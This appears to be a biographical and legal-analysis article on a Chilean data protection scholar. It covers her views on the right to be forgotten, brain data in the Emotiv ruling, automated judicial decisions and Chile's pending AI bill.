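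Donoso's co-author, Carlos Reusser, has written a book on the right to be forgotten, *El derecho al olvido en Chile*. In an April 2019 discussion, published as *Proyecto de ley que regula la protección y el tratamiento de datos* (Zaror, Reusser and colleagues, 2019), he said that "right to be forgotten" is a media name for the ordinary right to have data deleted, applied to the internet. He was glad that the reform bill no longer used the phrase, because judges kept rejecting claims on the ground that they couldn't find it in the law. He could not name one Supreme Court judgment on data protection worth remembering, saying that each had either a good result with poor reasoning or the reverse.

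The 2021 manual takes the same position. Donoso Abarca and Reusser Monsálvez equate the right to be forgotten with the right of cancellation in Article 12 of Law 19.628, which covers data stored without a legal basis as well as expired data. They call it incomprehensible that judges reject claims because the law doesn't use the popular name. They point out that no Chilean statute uses the phrase *non bis in idem* either, but nobody doubts the rule against trying a person twice for the same act. The 2023 decision repeats word for word one of the sentences they criticise, which comes from a 2017 Supreme Court judgment.

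They are right about the name, but that doesn't settle the cases against newspapers. Article 12 is of little use against a press archive because the statute exempts informing the public. It is more useful against a search engine, which is not reporting anything. It also fits Costeja's notices better than crime reports. The notices existed to attract bidders to an auction held some sixteen years before the ruling, so they had clearly served their purpose. It is much harder to say when a report of a serious crime has served its purpose.

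Like Donoso in 2016, the manual treats the right to be forgotten as nothing new and leaves room for balancing in each case. She had described it as akin to amnesty, whereas the manual bases it on a right that Chileans have had since 1999. The manual also reverses her view on search engines. It endorses the reasoning of Google Spain and applies it to Chile, where Google's processing falls under Law 19.628 because the company has a subsidiary and a data centre there.

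The manual also criticizes an argument that resembles one of Donoso's: some critics say a right to be forgotten cannot exist because nobody can be obliged to forget. The manual calls this a straw man that groups opposed to deletion duties for Google often repeat in Chile. Donoso had used the impossibility of forgetting for a different purpose, to show that society needed agreed blocks on access, so the criticism doesn't really apply to her argument.

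Reusser had published on these subjects before the manual appeared and may well have drafted the passage. But Donoso put her name to it, and it is later and more carefully argued than the spoken interview, so the road-owner comparison is a poor guide to what she thinks now.

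## Neurodata and artificial intelligence

Donoso set out her view of neurodata, meaning data recorded from a person's brain or nervous system, in a short essay on a 2023 Supreme Court ruling against Emotiv, an American company that sells a headset for reading brain signals. She argues that the old data protection statute covers more than judges and companies assume, even when a problem has a new name. The 2021 manual takes a similar approach to the right to be forgotten. Her later work on artificial intelligence is harder to describe because the programmes list the titles of her talks and classes but not her conclusions.

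### Girardi v. Emotiv

The headset, called Insight, is a band with sensors that pick up the brain's electrical activity from outside the skull. It produces data on the wearer's gestures, movements, preferences, reaction times and mental activity. Guido Girardi, a doctor and former senator, bought and used one, then filed a *recurso de protección*, a fast constitutional action against violations of basic rights. He objected to how Emotiv stored and used his recordings, and warned of surveillance, weak security and commercial trade in brain data.

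The case tested Law 21.383, a 2021 constitutional amendment that requires science and technology to serve people and respect their life and physical and mental integrity. The amendment also gives special protection to brain activity and the information that comes from it. Emotiv replied that the risks were hypothetical and that it obeyed the law. It said it anonymised and encrypted the recordings it kept for research, so nobody could trace them to a user.

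Girardi lost in the Santiago Court of Appeals, but on 9 August 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled in his favour. It ordered Emotiv to delete his brain data and told the public health institute and the customs authority to assess the headset, but did not ban it. The court also required express consent for using such data in scientific research and applied the purpose principle to it.

*En defensa de los neuroderechos* (Sánchez, Colombara and Monti, 2024) collects comments on the ruling from about forty experts, including Donoso. The editors are not neutral, since they describe the lawsuit as part of their own campaign for "neurorights", proposed rights to protect the mind from technology, but they invited contributors who disagreed with them.

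### Why Donoso counts brain recordings as sensitive data

Donoso thinks the court was right to grant the action. She writes that sensors have moved from household objects to the body, and that the headset collected data without the wearer feeling it or being able to control it. Girardi couldn't know for certain what Emotiv was recording or what it would do with the results, and he couldn't see how the software worked. She reads the amendment as forbidding anyone to use human beings as instruments of technical or economic progress. She says the idea is old and already appears in UNESCO's text on the human genome. She adds that people cannot give up this protection, because doing so would damage their dignity.

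That last point may have consequences that Donoso doesn't pursue. Chilean data protection law accepts consent as a justification for processing even sensitive data. If the protection of the brain can't be given up, a customer who clicks "accept" may not have authorised anything. Tomás de la Quadra-Salcedo, another contributor to the collection, does pursue these consequences. He compares brain data to organs, which nobody can validly sell, and asks whether people should be free to hand over such data for purposes other than health. He worries most about a company that holds recordings from millions of people and uses their weaknesses to influence elections and markets. Donoso focuses on the individual user and doesn't say whether fully informed consent would have changed the outcome for Emotiv.

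Her main legal claim is that the amendment does not create a new category of information. She would read its words on brain data together with the constitution's existing guarantee of private life and personal data, and then apply Law 19.628 in two steps:

1. Recordings of somebody's brain activity are information about an identifiable person, so they count as personal data.
2. The statute's list of sensitive data does not mention the brain, but the list only gives examples. Other data are sensitive if processing them creates a risk of arbitrary discrimination or harm to the person's dignity.

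The second step repeats her 2011 argument about genetic data, and the wider definition in Law 21.719 makes that step easier to defend. The first step is less secure. If Emotiv had anonymised a recording so that nobody could link it to a person again, the recording would no longer be personal data. Donoso answers that an interested party's mere declaration isn't enough to take data outside the statute. She is right, but she doesn't say what would count as proof. The recordings in Girardi's own account are an easier case, because Emotiv could delete his data only if it could still tell which data were his.

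Donoso also says that the ruling recognised brain data as sensitive. María Julia Giorgelli, a data protection specialist, praises the decision in the same collection but complains that the court did not specify this. If Giorgelli is right, the classification is Donoso's own and a later court could decline to follow it.

Donoso did not think the ruling was enough. Emotiv's court filings and its lawyers' statements to the press had persuaded her that the amendment was still unclear to those who had to interpret it. She wanted Congress to pass two bills. One became Law 21.719, and the other would have changed the statutes on research with human subjects and on medical devices. She also wanted every business, research project or neuroscience activity to assess its effects on people's rights. Such assessments would help with the problem she had described in 2016, that people don't complain about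 uses of their data they can't see. Few other headset buyers would take the maker to the Supreme Court as Girardi did, since he was a former senator with a campaign behind him.

### Talks and classes known by title

Three months after the ruling, on 7 November 2023, Donoso gave a paper, "Neurodata, before and after the data protection rules", at a conference on artificial intelligence and law in Santiago. The programme, Universidad Autónoma de Chile's *III Jornadas Nacionales de Inteligencia Artificial y Derecho* (2023), lists it in a panel on neurorights, where Isabel Cornejo Plaza spoke about the Emotiv ruling. Girardi had given the opening lecture that morning. Law 21.719 was still a bill, so "after" in the title may refer to the coming reform, but it could also refer to the 1999 statute. The essay is the best guide to Donoso's views at the time, although it can't show what she told the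 conference.

That same year she supervised law student Marzuca Abumohor's thesis, *Neuroderecho* (2023), which examines the amendment and the companion bill on "neuroprotection".

In 2025 Donoso turned to artificial intelligence in the courts. On 19 March she taught an 80-minute class on UNESCO's standards, part of the department of procedure's 18-hour online course on the subject for judges, prosecutors and lawyers. According to the Universidad de Chile's programme, her class followed one on European regulation by Lorenzo Bujosa Vadell of Salamanca. On 14 May she gave a talk with the same title at a faculty seminar on artificial intelligence and access to justice, according to the programme of the Universidad de Chile's *Seminario Internacional Inteligencia Artificial y Acceso a la Justicia* (2025). Ruth Israel López covered the Chilean rules in March, and she and Danielle Zaror covered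 them in May.

The main UNESCO standard on AI is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a non-binding text that its member states adopted in November 2021. It recommends that governments prepare judges for cases involving AI, and preserve human oversight and judicial independence where judges use AI themselves. It also recommends safeguarding personal data throughout a system's life, taking particular care with sensitive data, and letting people see and erase data about themselves. These passages fit the audience and Donoso's specialism, but there is no record of which ones she discussed or whether she thought them adequate.

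### Machines that judge people

Donoso Abarca says more about AI in the 2021 manual on informatics law that she wrote with Reusser Monsálvez. They describe software that proposes a decision to a judge and software that decides the dispute itself, as some mobile apps do when a host and a guest disagree about a rented home. Their main example from the justice system is Prometea, an Argentine program trained on thousands of rulings and legal opinions. When a new case arrives, it looks for similar ones and drafts a proposed decision.

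Donoso and Reusser say that Prometea emulates the work of a judge, but by their own description it drafts the opinions that a deputy attorney general sends to the court. Its role in the judgment is therefore less direct than they suggest, even if an overworked court may end up following the draft.

Donoso and Reusser object on principle to leaving the decision to a machine. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Donoso and Reusser say the rule protects human dignity, because without it a machine would be judging a human being. The 1999 Chilean statute contained no such right, but they thought lawyers could derive one from the constitutional guarantees of data protection, equality before the law and dignity. They also note that the European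 rule has exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract, and suggest that an employment contract might qualify.

The word "solely" matters a great deal for courts. A judge who checks Prometea's draft before signing it has made the decision. Signing fifty drafts in an afternoon arguably doesn't count as deciding, although the paperwork looks the same. The manual doesn't specify how much checking is enough. Bujosa and Nicolás Carrasco, not Donoso, taught the 2025 course's sessions on automated rulings and due process and on Prometea as a success story.

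Elsewhere in the manual, Donoso and Reusser argue that statutes should set out rights and duties without prescribing a technology, since Congress works slowly and a rule tied to one product may be obsolete before it takes effect. They criticise the Santiago Court of Appeals for allowing notaries to authorise signatures remotely only by video call, when other methods were at least as reliable. They add a principle of "minimum intervention", under which legislators should pass only the rules strictly needed to adapt the legal system, especially where new rules would disturb traditional legal categories.

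### The AI bill

Data protection law already applies to any AI system that uses personal data. If an employer buys software that ranks job applicants partly by their court records, Law 21.719 will allow an applicant to ask what data the employer holds, have errors corrected and object to a fully automated rejection. An AI statute would add duties for the company that built the software and the employer that uses it, and these would apply before any applicant complains. It would also cover systems that use no personal data.

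President Gabriel Boric's government sent Congress such a bill on 7 May 2024. Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República* (2024) defines AI broadly, as machine-based systems that infer predictions, content, recommendations or decisions from the information they receive. The bill drew on the EU's AI rules and principles agreed at UNESCO and the OECD, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con enfoque basado en riesgos gobierno presenta proyecto de ley* (2024). The Chamber of Deputies asked the Supreme Court for its opinion on 8 May (Poder Judicial de Chile, 2024), and the court responded in June. Congress later merged the bill with an earlier one from 2023.

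CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* (2026) describes the text now before the Senate. It sorts AI systems into four levels of risk:

| Risk | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Banned, including social scoring, manipulation of behaviour that causes harm and, with narrow exceptions, live remote biometric recognition in public places |
| High | Stricter limits and more duties; the bill singles out education, employment, health and public order |
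| Limited | Fewer duties, in line with the lower risk |
| No evident risk | The lightest treatment |

The 2024 text gave the future data protection agency the power to punish violations. CNN Chile describes the current text in more general terms, saying it creates an institutional structure to supervise compliance, audit high-risk systems and impose fines of up to 20,000 UTM, the same maximum as in Law 21.719. Using one agency for both laws makes sense where the same hiring software might violate both, but it would make the AI law depend on an agency that has not started work.

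The bill covers providers, users, importers and distributors domiciled in Chile, whether Chilean or foreign. On that description, it might not cover a company like Emotiv that sells from the United States, unless the company had a Chilean office, but it would cover a Chilean importer of the company's headsets.

The most important criticism comes from Ximena Lincolao, science minister in President José Antonio Kast's current government, who called the bill "incongruous" and objected that it follows European law in concentrating on preventing risks and prohibiting uses. T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reported in August that she planned to replace the whole text with one closer to the approach of the United States or Singapore, which would encourage investment and innovation. Experts replied in Corvalán's *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno*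 (2026) that the challenge was to cut bureaucracy while protecting people's rights.

Lincolao has a point that a small Chilean firm may struggle with the cost of duties modelled on European ones. But the bill already puts most of those duties on the riskier systems, and an investment incentive doesn't help an applicant whom a hiring program has wrongly rejected. Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) reported legal, technical and fiscal objections to her draft from the president's advisers and two ministries. The fiscal objections concerned a plan to let technology firms write off their investments immediately for tax purposes.

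The Senate's committee on science and the future waited for the replacement text, but it did not arrive. In November 2026 the committee unanimously approved the existing bill in general, which sent the bill to the full Senate. The committee also provisionally set 4 December as the deadline for amendments, including the government's.

Donoso has no known public position on the bill. The manual's call for minimum intervention could support Lincolao's case for lighter rules, and its objection to machines judging people could support strict duties for high-risk systems. However, Donoso and Reusser wrote both passages about three years before the government presented the bill, so neither can be taken as her opinion of it.
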